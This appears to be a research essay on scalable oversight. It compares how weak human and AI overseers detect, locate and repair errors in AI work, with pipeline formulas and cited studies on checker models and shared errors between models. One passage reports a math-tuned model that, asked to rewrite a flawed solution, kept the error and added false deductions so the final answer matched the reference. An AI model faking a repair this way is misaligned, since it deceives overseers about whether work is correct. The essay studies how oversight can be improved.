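# Detecting, Locating and Repairing Errors: Which Step of Oversight Can Weak Overseers Do?

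## The three steps of checking work, and who the weak overseer is

AI systems now write programs, proofs and analyses that the people responsible for them could not have produced themselves, or not in the time they had. Somebody still has to check this work, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) describe it as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight when training AI models, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. An overseer can therefore be short of attention, the limit in the 2016 definition, or of ability, the limit in the 2022 one.

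### Detection, localization and repair

Checking takes three steps when the aim is correct work. Detection is deciding whether a piece of work contains an error, without saying where. Localization is identifying where the error arose, such as a step in a calculation, a line of code, a claim or an action. Repair is changing the work to remove the error and its consequences.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, formally defines the three steps for mathematics. A problem *P* has a solution *S*, a sequence of steps *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ ending in an answer *A*. Detection takes *P* and *S* and returns a verdict, correct or incorrect. Localization takes *P* and an incorrect *S* and returns the number *k* of the first wrong step. Correction takes *P*, *S* and optionally *k*, and returns a new solution whose answer matches the true one. Because *k* is optional, the definition leaves open whether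 correcting a solution requires knowing where it first went wrong.

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, puts 15 pens aside, packs the rest in bags of 9 and sells each full bag for 4 euros. A model works out the takings:

1. 12 × 8 = 96 pens
2. 96 − 15 = 71 pens
3. 71 pens in bags of 9 make 7 bags, with 8 pens left over
4. 7 × 4 = 28 euros

The subtraction is wrong. It should give 81 pens, which fill exactly 9 bags and bring in 36 euros.

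An overseer who already knows that the answer is 36 can see at once that the solution is wrong, but not where the error is. An overseer who doesn't know the answer may notice the 8 leftover pens and blame step 3, because exercises of this kind usually leave no remainder. But step 3 correctly divides 71 by 9. The error was made in step 2 and only becomes visible in step 3. Repairing step 3 makes the solution worse. If the overseer adds an eighth, short bag so that no pens are left over, the takings come to 32 euros and the solution has two errors. The repair has to start at step 2 and then redo steps 3 and 4, because both depend on the 71. Only step 1 is worth keeping. It is the clean prefix, meaning the part of the work before the first error.

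Like the overseer who blames the remainder, models sometimes place an error later than it occurred. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six language models to find the first wrong step in students' solutions. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the error much too late, but they showed no such tendency with calculation slips. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models with 14 billion parameters or more placed the error too late in 30 percent of cases when they worked in free text, and in 25 percent when they worked in separate numbered thoughts. If a model then resumes from just before the supposed error, the steps it keeps still contain the real one. Three Claude models provided the reference locations in that study and agreed unanimously 68 percent of the time,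 so some of the "late" answers may be matters of opinion.

### What each step asks of the overseer

Detecting an error requires comparing the work with something else, such as an answer key, a test, or a second solution. An overseer who has such a standard doesn't need to understand the work. Detecting an error is logically distinct from locating it, but an overseer without a standard often has to find the error to know there is one. When she redoes the subtraction and gets 81, for example, she learns at the same time that there is an error and where it is.

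Localizing an error requires a search, which gets harder as the work gets longer. Srivatsa and colleagues tested models on school problems, whose solutions average about six steps, and on more advanced problems, whose solutions average about thirteen. Random guessing found the first wrong step 18 percent of the time in the school problems and under 10 percent in the advanced ones. Even with a full reference solution, the best model found the right step in only 64 percent of the school problems and 50 percent of the advanced ones. A reference solution may take a different route from the student's, in which case their steps do not line up. The models were from 2024, so these percentages should not be applied to current ones.

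To repair an error, the overseer must be able to do the work herself, at least from the wrong step onwards. In the pens example, this takes some arithmetic. With a research-level proof, she may be unable to do it even when she knows which line is wrong. She can return the line to the system that wrote it and ask for another attempt, but then she has to check the new work, starting again with detection.

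The steps require different skills, so ability at one is a poor guide to ability at another. In Srivatsa and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for mathematics, solved the problems well but was the worst of the six models at locating errors in students' solutions when given a reference solution. When told to rewrite a student's solution correctly, it often left the first error in place and added further false deductions to make the final answer match the reference. A check of only the final answer would count this as a repair. Across all the models and prompts, solving a problem was only weakly correlated with locating the error in a student's solution to it.

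Li also found that detection and correction rates differed when older models checked their own wrong answers. GPT-3.5 recognized 82 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong and corrected 27 percent of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognized 10 percent and corrected 29 percent. It may have corrected more errors than it recognized because a model that works through a problem again can get it right without noticing the original error. Li's detection scores cover only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100 percent.

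### Who the weak overseer is

A weak overseer is a person or model that checks work it could not reliably have produced itself. Weakness is relative to the work, so a topology professor is a strong overseer of her students' homework but a weak overseer of a proof she could not have found.

Humans are the original weak overseers. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the more central difficulty for them is the number of actions an AI takes, rather than the subtlety usually imagined. A person could understand any one action after long investigation, but the budget per action is too small to do this every time. In an example from the discussion under the essay, a programmer reviewing an AI's change to a code base has to understand parts of the code, the tests the AI added and the purpose of the change. She has to judge how good the change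 is, but she doesn't need to know the best possible one. Bodkin and colleagues likewise expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight well before experts become unable to understand it. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code anymore.

The overseer can also be an AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows for this by defining the problem in terms of systems whose capabilities may exceed those of a human "or otherwise weak" evaluator. An AI overseer is cheap enough to read everything, and an experimenter can choose how much weaker it is than the system it checks. It may also share that system's blind spots. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) describes conversations in which a model narrows down a set of candidates by asking questions and wrongly rules out the right one. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B ranked the earlier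 exclusions by how suspect they were, the average recovery cost was 21.2, against 12.5 with Loci, a method built for the purpose. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the model doing the ranking shares some of the errors that derailed the conversation.

Weak overseers may still be useful, because refuting a piece of work often takes less effort than producing it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, tested this at OpenAI with a code reviewer built on the same underlying model as the code writer, so the reviewer was weaker only in having less compute. With a small fraction of the writer's compute, it still caught a large share of the serious problems in the test set. However, the test set contained only problems that people had already confirmed, and the reviewer did consistently worse on code the model had written than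 on human code. The experiment did not measure whether the reviewer could catch errors that no human had noticed, which an overseer of a more capable system has most reason to fear.

People assisted by AI are the remaining kind of overseer. A person may read objections written by a critic model, or follow a debate in which two models argue for opposite answers, and then give the verdict herself. *READY or Not* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that human–AI teams do not reliably do better than their stronger member working alone, and that much depends on the design of the interaction and the reviewer's expertise. When the AI is the stronger member, adding a human may not improve the result. The review also warns that compulsory human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot perform the check.

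### The claim that localization is the bottleneck, and its rivals

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) attributed poor self-correction to difficulty finding the mistake, since the models tested could correct a mistake once given its location. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites that work and calls localization "the binding constraint". If the claim holds for weak overseers generally, effort should go into tools that locate errors, and overseers could do much of the remaining work.

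In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, human proofreaders missed 39 percent of the errors in unmarked passages, but when marks showed them the errors, they miscorrected only 7 percent. Repair was clearly not their difficulty. But a mark shows both that there is an error and where it is, and we can't tell from this experiment which of the two helped.

Detection may therefore be the bottleneck. The best support comes from Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. They gave 15 language models pairs of clinical notes that differed in one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. The models saw each note separately. Coin-flipping gets both notes of a pair right 25 percent of the time on balanced data, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. Yet the models consistently cited the relevant sentence, and in most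 cases where a model flagged both notes, it had picked out the sentence with the error in the faulty one. This shows that an overseer can look in the right place and still be unable to judge what is there. An overseer who always points at the subtraction, because people slip at subtractions, is right about the pens but would be just as suspicious of a correct solution. All 15 models had 70 billion parameters or fewer and were given no examples, so the finding may not extend to the strongest current systems.

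The other rival view is that locating errors often doesn't matter, because one can do the work over. Becker, in *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*, describes a 1986 study in which Flower and colleagues had people turn a coach's letter into a handout for first-year students. Expert writers detected only 58 percent of the problems the researchers had planted in the letter, but 91 percent were gone from their finished versions. Once the experts had seen one large problem, or enough small ones, they rewrote the text, which also removed problems they had never noticed. Someone who ignores the four lines about pens and solves the problem afresh is also replacing the work without locating the error.

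Rewriting takes skill, and a weak overseer by definition cannot be relied on to do the work herself. The students in the 1986 study added many new problems as they rewrote. The overseer can instead ask the stronger system for a fresh attempt, which may be sensible. But if the new answer is 36 and the old one was 28, she still has to detect which is wrong before she can decide which to believe. Redoing the work therefore removes the need for localization only if she can already tell good work from bad.

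### Oversight in practice in late 2026

Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols from the research literature in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early even to rank the main candidates for production agents. One candidate, process supervision, scores each intermediate step. It has done well in mathematics, where steps have checkable answers, but open-ended work by agents often lacks such answers.

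AI overseers have come into daily use in software. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI has an AI review every proposed change to its code, and they warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar reviewer and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai service. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, uses a classifier to decide from a change's risk whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, report that between June and September the number of merged changes more than doubled while the share that the team had to revert fell by over 40 percent. That is encouraging, though a team reverts only the changes in which somebody notices an error. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic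 Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the code in mind.

It is much less clear how people oversee such agents from day to day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or purely conceptual argument. Meanwhile, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship in November 2026. Its agents review changes, fix the problems they find and can approve the result. *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports the company's warning that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

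## How to measure each step and tell which one is the bottleneck

The bottleneck is the step that would raise final accuracy the most if the overseer did it perfectly. An overseer can be bad at a step that isn't the bottleneck. For example, one who gets half of her repairs wrong would gain little from better repair if she almost never locates the error.

### A formula for the whole pipeline

Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers, 600 of them right, and an overseer checks them all. She flags the answers she believes are wrong, identifies the step where each one went wrong, and tries to repair the answer from that step onward. The numbers in this example are invented.

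She leaves 75 percent of the 600 right answers alone and flags the other 150 by mistake. Her attempts to repair those 150 break 20 percent of them, or 30, so 570 right answers remain. She also flags 75 percent of the 400 wrong answers, or 300. She names the right step for half of these and repairs 80 percent of that half, which adds 120 right answers. She names a wrong step for the other half and repairs only 20 percent of it, which adds 30. She ends up with 720 right answers, so accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.72.

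The same reckoning works for any rates:

- *A* is the starting accuracy.
- *r*, the recall, is the share of wrong answers that she flags.
- *s*, the specificity, is the share of right answers that she leaves alone.
- *L* is her localization accuracy, the share of flagged wrong answers for which she names the right step.
- *c* and *c′* are her repair rates from the right step and from a wrong one.
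- *d* is the share of wrongly flagged right answers that she breaks.

A right answer stays right if she leaves it alone, with probability *s*, or if she flags it but does not break it, with probability (1−*s*)(1−*d*). A wrong answer becomes right only if she flags it and then repairs it, from the right step or in spite of the wrong one. The final accuracy *A′* is therefore

*A′* = *A*[*s* + (1−*s*)(1−*d*)] + (1−*A*)·*r*·[*Lc* + (1−*L*)*c′*]

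Researchers can find the bottleneck by perfecting one step at a time and leaving the others unchanged. Perfect detection means that *r* and *s* are both 1.

| | *L* = 0.5 | *L* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.72 | 0.774 |
| Perfect detection | 0.80 | 0.872 |
| Perfect localization | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Perfect repair from the right step (*c* = 1) | 0.75 | 0.822 |

Localization is narrowly the bottleneck when she names the right step half the time. At 80 percent, detection is the bottleneck by a wide margin, and improving localization would help the least of the three steps. With the other rates unchanged, the bottleneck switches from localization to detection at an *L* of about 0.54.

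Much also depends on how much a correct location helps with repair. Perfect localization adds (1−*A*)·*r*·(1−*L*)·(*c*−*c′*), which is zero for someone who repairs equally well from any location, for instance by redoing the work. If *c′* is 0.3 instead of 0.2, perfect detection already beats perfect localization at *L* = 0.5, by 0.82 to 0.81. *c* is then about 2.7 times *c′*, the average ratio that *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports between resuming from a clean prefix and resuming from one that still contains the error.

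For a weak overseer, the starting accuracy may matter most, because the system she checks is usually right. If the overseer with *L* = 0.5 checks a batch with an accuracy of 0.95, she lowers it to 0.92, because the batch has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones she could break. Perfect localization alone would raise the result only to 0.93, still worse than not checking, while perfect specificity alone, meaning no false alarms, would raise it to 0.97. As the checked system improves, false alarms become the main problem, unless repairs very rarely break right answers.

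### The formula on real data

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the outer form of this formula for models that revise their own answers. Accuracy after revision is *A* times the share of right answers the model keeps, plus (1−*A*) times the share of wrong answers it fixes. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3 8B started at 71.0 percent accuracy, kept 91.7 percent of its right answers, fixed 44.9 percent of its wrong ones and rose to 78.1 percent. GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8 percent of its right answers but fell from 93.6 to 92.1 percent, because it had few wrong answers to fix and fixed only 23.9 percent of them. Both models are now old, but revision can lower a strong current system's accuracy in the same way on any task where it is nearly always right.

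Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, derived an equivalent formula for the error rate. They checked language models' chemical claims against databases and, when a claim failed, gave the model the reference value and asked again. Each flag concerned a single claim, so detecting an error also located it, and the formula has no *L*. For molecular formulas, the models' initial error rate was 22 percent, the checker caught 82 percent of the errors, and the models repaired 97 percent of those. Ignoring false alarms, this predicts a remaining error rate of 4.5 percent, close to the measured 4 percent. Perfect detection would reduce the predicted rate to below 1 percent, while perfect repair would leave it at about 4 percent, so detection was the bottleneck.

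Better detection does not always reduce errors. For formation energies, another kind of chemical claim, the checker caught only 19 percent of errors, so Polat and colleagues added a second detector that flagged a claim when repeated samples from the model disagreed. Recall rose to about 94 percent, but the error rate did not fall. The new detector could not supply a reference value, and only 46 percent of the answers that the models regenerated after a flag were correct. It also flagged 94 percent of one model's correct answers. Perfecting one step while holding the others fixed is a thought experiment, and in practice a new detector may change both the false alarms and the chance of repair.

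Raising recall tends to lower specificity, so an overseer who merely becomes more suspicious is not moving towards perfect detection. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found that they could make a checking model stricter by adjusting its internal activations at the paragraph break before it judges a step. With a uniform push towards strictness, the model caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. Yang and colleagues saw the same trade-off with prompts. When they urged Llama 3 8B to be critical, the share of wrong answers it fixed rose from 29 to 49 percent, averaged over three tasks, and the share of right answers it kept fell from 91 to 68 percent. If 60 percent of the initial answers were right, those averages would give a final accuracy of 66 percent without the urging and 60 percent with it.

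Repeating the check has limits too. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the keeping and fixing rates as constant from round to round, which limits the accuracy that repetition can reach. The invented overseer with *L* = 0.5 keeps 95 percent of right answers and fixes 37.5 percent of wrong ones, so repeated checks move her accuracy toward 0.375/(0.05 + 0.375), or about 0.88, and lower the accuracy of any batch that starts above that level.

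In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, however, the rates changed over the rounds. The models flagged more of the wrong answers in later rounds, but also far more of the right ones. This is probably partly selection, since right answers that the model recognizes as right leave the loop. Over all rounds, recall was 76 percent and specificity was 75 percent, almost the same as the invented rates, yet the models corrected only 11 percent of the initially wrong answers and broke 4 percent of the right ones. At those rates, checking lowers the accuracy of any batch that starts above about 73 percent.

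The paper concludes that self-verification, meaning detection, remains the bottleneck, but its experiments do not quite establish this. The researchers supplied oracle information (the truth about one step of the pipeline) only for the verdict, so the models always had to find the location themselves. Ranking the two steps requires supplying the true verdict in one run and the true location in another, then comparing the gains. The location must be correct for this comparison to work. When Li gave models hints about where they had gone wrong, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 27 percent to 15 percent. But the hints came from the model's own attempt at localization, so the result is weak evidence of how much a correct hint would help.

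### Why the first error is harder to find than a wrong step

Suppose a solution goes wrong at step *k* and the overseer judges the steps in order. To name the first error she has to pass *k*−1 good steps and then reject the bad one. If *s* and *r* now stand for her specificity and recall per step, and her judgements are independent, she succeeds with probability

*s*^(*k*−1) · *r*

With *s* = 0.95, *r* = 0.9 and an error at step 10, her chance of locating the error is 0.95⁹ × 0.9, or about 0.57. She judges an average of 94.5 percent of the ten steps correctly but misses the location in about 43 percent of cases.

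Her detection, meanwhile, looks excellent. She flags this solution at least 94 percent of the time, because a false alarm at an earlier step also counts as a flag. In 37 percent of cases, she is right that the solution is wrong but points to a step that is fine. False alarms also mean that she accepts a flawless ten-step solution only 60 percent of the time. The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that judgements are independent, and someone who has misread the problem will misjudge several steps together.

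*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) measured both abilities on the same kind of material. Chi and Wang took chains of logical deductions that a symbolic prover had verified, corrupted one step, had the prover recompute everything after it, and translated the result into English. They therefore knew where the first error was. Five models judged 100 such chains of 7 to 10 steps.

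| Model | Judging every step | Naming the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.941 | 0.825 |
| GPT-5 | 0.866 | 0.575 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.632 | 0.103 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.608 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o | 0.479 | 0.160 |

If a model judges good and bad steps equally well, the compounding formula gives GPT-5's score when errors occur at about the fourth step, Gemini's at about the third, DeepSeek's near the second and Kimi's near the fifth. Because the required position varies by model, compounding explains the direction of the gap better than its size.

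Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Chi and Wang labelled every step after the first error as invalid in the training data. If the test labels follow the same rule, a model that places the first error at step 6 of 8 instead of step 5 still judges seven of the eight steps correctly, but gets no credit for locating the first error.

The gap also appears with errors that nobody planted. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade every step of 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, written by leading models of the time. GPT-5's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong items, was 86.5 percent for single steps, 89.7 for whole solutions and 70.6 for finding the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.4, 85.7 and 52.5. When the researchers instead had Gemini mark every step and took the first one it marked as wrong, its score for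 finding the first error rose to 66.1. A low localization score may therefore partly reflect how the experimenter asks the question.

Some errors involve no false statement. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), only 33 percent of failed first attempts at a set of problems contained a false equation. One of the other attempts multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never called for, and calculated correctly from there. An overseer who checks only the arithmetic will always miss that mistake. Her recall per step depends on the type of error, so her average recall on easy slips is weak evidence of how well she handles wrong plans.

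### Comparing scores across steps

The lowest score in a table may not mark the bottleneck, because random guessing scores higher on some tasks than on others. It gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right. Naming the first error in a solution of *n* steps, or saying there is none, allows *n*+1 possible answers, so a random guess is right once in *n*+1 times. GPT-4o's 0.479 for judging steps is therefore worse than random guessing, while its 0.160 for first errors is slightly better than choosing at random among 7 to 10 steps. Pandit and colleagues set the level of random guessing at 50 for all their tasks, so they describe a specialized checking model that scored 37 on first errors as far below chance. But random guessing would score only about 10 on solutions of about nine steps.

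Counting near misses as correct also raises the score expected by chance. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models of very different strength found errors in 237 solutions to hard physics questions. Without access to the answer, the models flagged a faulty solution and named the exact step in 26 percent of cases on average. Also accepting the step just before or after the correct one raised this to 37 percent, but the score for flagging the same solutions and choosing the step at random rose by even more. The score corrected for chance, (score − chance)/(1 − chance), was 0.20 under both rules, so the looser rule did not reveal any skill that the stricter one had missed.

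Whether a near miss should count depends on its direction. A late flag leaves the error in place, as in the pens example, but an early one discards only some good work. In the physics study, 15 percent of faulty solutions were flagged too early and 21 percent too late, so a single number for "within one step" would combine harmless mistakes with harmful ones.

The 26 percent also understates the *L* of the pipeline formula. It treats unflagged faulty solutions as failures of localization, so it equals *r* times *L*. The models flagged 62 percent of the faulty solutions, which makes *L* about 0.42. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the models the correct final answer, most of the improvement was in detection. Exact localization rose from 26 to 38 percent, but the models now flagged 84 percent of the faulty solutions, so *L* rose only to about 0.45. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.80, and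 much of that gain needed no reading of the argument. A rule that flags any solution whose final answer differs from the correct one would have reached 0.89.

A checker that always gives the same verdict can score well on a skewed sample. Of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 in *Hard2Verify*, 68 contained a wrong step, so a checker that rejected all of them would be 94 percent accurate. Recall alone can mislead in the same way, even on a balanced sample. In the physics study, DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 97 percent of the faulty solutions, more than any other model, but it also flagged 92 percent of the sound ones, a specificity of 8 percent. Claude Fable 5, the best model overall, caught 73 percent of the faulty solutions with a specificity of 96 percent.

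Many studies guard against this with an F1 score, but they define it differently. The ordinary F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are really wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of finding first errors, instead uses the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on wrong solutions, *x*, and on right ones, *y*, which is 2*xy*/(*x*+*y*). This score is near zero if either accuracy is. On the first-error task in *Hard2Verify*, Llama 3.3 70B had a balanced accuracy of 49.4 and an F1 of this kind of 2.5. Together these imply that it passed about 98 percent of the right solutions and found the error in about 1 percent of the wrong ones. *PRMBench* (2025) uses a weighted sum of two F1 scores, so its results are not comparable with either kind. *ProcessBench* gives a checker credit for a wrong solution only if it names the right step,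 so its F1 mixes detection with localization and can't measure either one separately.

Labels are less certain for localization than for detection. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent on the exact step and 64 percent within one step. A model that located errors as well as these annotators would score badly against any one annotator's labels. On the 19 faulty solutions where the human label, the AI label and the final verdict matched on the step, models without the answer located the exact step 38 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent overall. Those errors may have been easier to locate, but disagreement about where an error begins probably accounts for some of the apparent weakness in localization.

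## Detecting an error without locating it, and when that is enough

An overseer can often learn that an answer is wrong without reading the steps behind it. If she only needs to know whether the answer is wrong, her ability to locate the error doesn't limit her, however poor it is.

### Signals that something is wrong

A failed test is the plainest sign of an error. The overseer can run a program on inputs whose correct output she knows, or check an answer against a condition it has to meet, such as that a shop can't sell a negative number of pens. A fail is strong evidence of an error if the test is sound, but a pass is weaker evidence of correctness because it covers only what somebody thought to test. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, collected 488 programs that three language models had written and that failed a thorough set of tests. Of these, 212 passed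 every test that a user would have seen.

Without a test, she can put the same question to the model several times and measure how much the answers vary. A common measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and is high when they fall into many groups. She doesn't need an answer key or knowledge of the subject, but she will miss any mistake the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that such errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently made an error.

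Measuring the model's own confidence takes less computation, because the model does not have to generate further answers. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it might write next, and the overseer can average the model's uncertainty over the whole answer. This method misses errors that the model makes confidently.

The remaining signal is disagreement between different models. In March 2026, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read a question together with the first model's answer, and measured how improbable the second model found that answer. Their main score, cross-model perplexity, is

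exp(−(1/*T*) · Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ))

where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*(*y*ₜ) is the probability that the checking model gives to token *t*, having read everything before it. A high score means that the checker would have been unlikely to write this answer. The score averages over all the tokens, so it gives one number for the answer and no location.

Gorbett and Jana paired seven models from five families, ranging from 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.727 and the answering model's own uncertainty 0.595. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the two were closer, at 0.623 and 0.584. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the model's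 own uncertainty was slightly better when the model had no passage to consult, at 0.779 against 0.750.

For pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five points, they also compared other signals:

| Signal (AUROC) | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Ten samples from the answering model (semantic entropy) | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
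| Checker answers the question itself | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Checker judges whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |

In mathematics, by far the best signal came from having the checker solve the problem and comparing answers. A weak overseer can't rely on that, because she may not be able to solve the problem.

On MMLU, a checker didn't have to be much stronger than the model it checked. AUROC was almost unrelated to the gap in accuracy between the two models, and models of the same size from different families did as well as much stronger checkers. But models of the same size can differ in ability. In one of the best pairs, Qwen 7B answered 72 percent of the questions correctly, and OLMo 7B, the model it checked, answered 56 percent correctly. On TriviaQA, stronger checkers did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 for large gaps and 0.59 for small ones, presumably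 because a checker has to have learned the fact that the other model got wrong.

No checker in the study was weaker than the model it checked, so the results don't show what a weak overseer could do. In the closest case, Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, where their accuracy differed by one point. Its AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing.

### When two overseers agree because both are wrong

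Disagreement can only expose errors that the models don't share. In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the rest. They had pairs drawn from 15 models, with up to 405 billion parameters, judge the same fixed claims, and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate of false agreement is

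*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*·√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)·*p*₂(1−*p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4 percent of false claims would get past both models. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, 9.8 percent would.

Measuring this rate normally requires knowing which claims are false. The consistency floor gives a minimum without that knowledge. Each claim is paired with its opposite, for instance 61 < 72 with 61 > 72 (both written out in words), so that exactly one is true. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and the floor is the fraction of pairs where this happens. In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true claim, so the floor is 6 percent, while the real rate of false agreement is 10 percent. In the other 4 pairs, the models accept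 the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as agreement on the truth without labels.

On three of the datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, 8 to 37 percent of what two models both accepted was false, but the floor was only 2 to 11 percent. The floor is least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves, because it approaches zero however many errors they share.

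Choosing a checker from another model family, as the March study might suggest, did little to reduce false agreement when Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activations. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors, 0.26 against 0.36 with one kind of classifier, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another kind it rose slightly. The formula shows why so little changed. For two models that each accept 20 percent of false claims, that drop in correlation lowers false agreement from 9.8 to 8.2 percent, whereas halving both error rates instead would lower it to 4.2 percent. The two studies are compatible, because disagreement can be a good sign of error even if many errors cause no disagreement. For a weak overseer, however, this means that having a different point of view does little to make up for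 being inaccurate.

### How an account of the work shifts the threshold

An AI overseer often receives both a system's answer and an account of how the system did the work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) found that a confident account made some overseers too suspicious. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria. Each recommendation either met all the criteria or violated exactly one, and the models could always see the review that revealed the violation. The account ranged from nothing to an eight-step description. When the recommendation was wrong, that description falsely claimed that the violated criterion had been verified.

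The overseers caught at least 99 percent of the errors on average, whatever the account, and named the right criterion in 98 percent of those catches. But when the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the overseers rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations without an account and 60 percent with the longest one. They objected on less evidence, though they were no worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Qwen3-Next-80B's false alarm rate rose from 58 to 96 percent. Its confidence didn't indicate which rejections were wrong, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Two Claude Opus models changed much less.

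In about 60 percent of the false alarms, the overseer's stated reason was that the review didn't make clear which restaurant it was about. Adding the restaurant's name to each review cut the odds of a false alarm by two thirds, though with the three other models, false alarms still became more common as accounts got longer. Someone who received only the verdict "reject" would have had to redo the check, but could have dismissed many of the false alarms at once if the reason had been included.

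The experiment used only 19 items, all about restaurants, so the percentages are uncertain despite the 4,551 judgements. The evidence was also always in view, so the experiment can't show whether a long account helps hide a subtler error.

### What a bare verdict is enough for

An overseer who can tell only whether an answer is right can still reject it, ask for a new one, pick the best of several, or reward the model in training when it gets the answer right. She can do all of this without knowing where the error is, which is one reason to doubt that localization is the bottleneck.

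Rejecting the work is enough when the overseer can do without it, though she will also reject some good work. A second attempt may take little effort and help a lot. *IterSynth* (2026) describes a search agent with 8 billion parameters that sometimes gave an answer that didn't address the question. Resampling the step once when this happened, with no explanation of what was wrong, raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points on three benchmarks.

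A second attempt can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Detection Is Not Enough* derives when retrying flagged answers raises accuracy. If retries fix a share *R* of the flagged wrong answers and break a share *D* of the flagged right ones, accuracy rises only when the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong exceeds *D*/(*R*+*D*). For LLaMA-2-7B, an old and weak model, *R* was 12.3 percent and *D* was 74.6 percent, so at least 86 percent of the flagged answers had to be wrong. The actual share was 87.6 percent, and retrying raised the number of correct answers by 8 out of 1,319 questions. A perfect detector would have raised it by only about 66 with the same number of retries. For a model whose retries fix half of the flagged wrong answers and break one in twenty of the flagged right ones, only 9 percent of the flagged answers need to be wrong.

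Picking the best of several answers works well with an exact checker. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) tested a model on 63 problems that asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The model solved 79.4 percent of the problems with 32 fresh samples and 69.8 percent with 32 rounds of repair. Where no exact checker exists, the selector is less reliable. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that the computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, and that extra samples don't help if the selector is biased or the samples are too alike.

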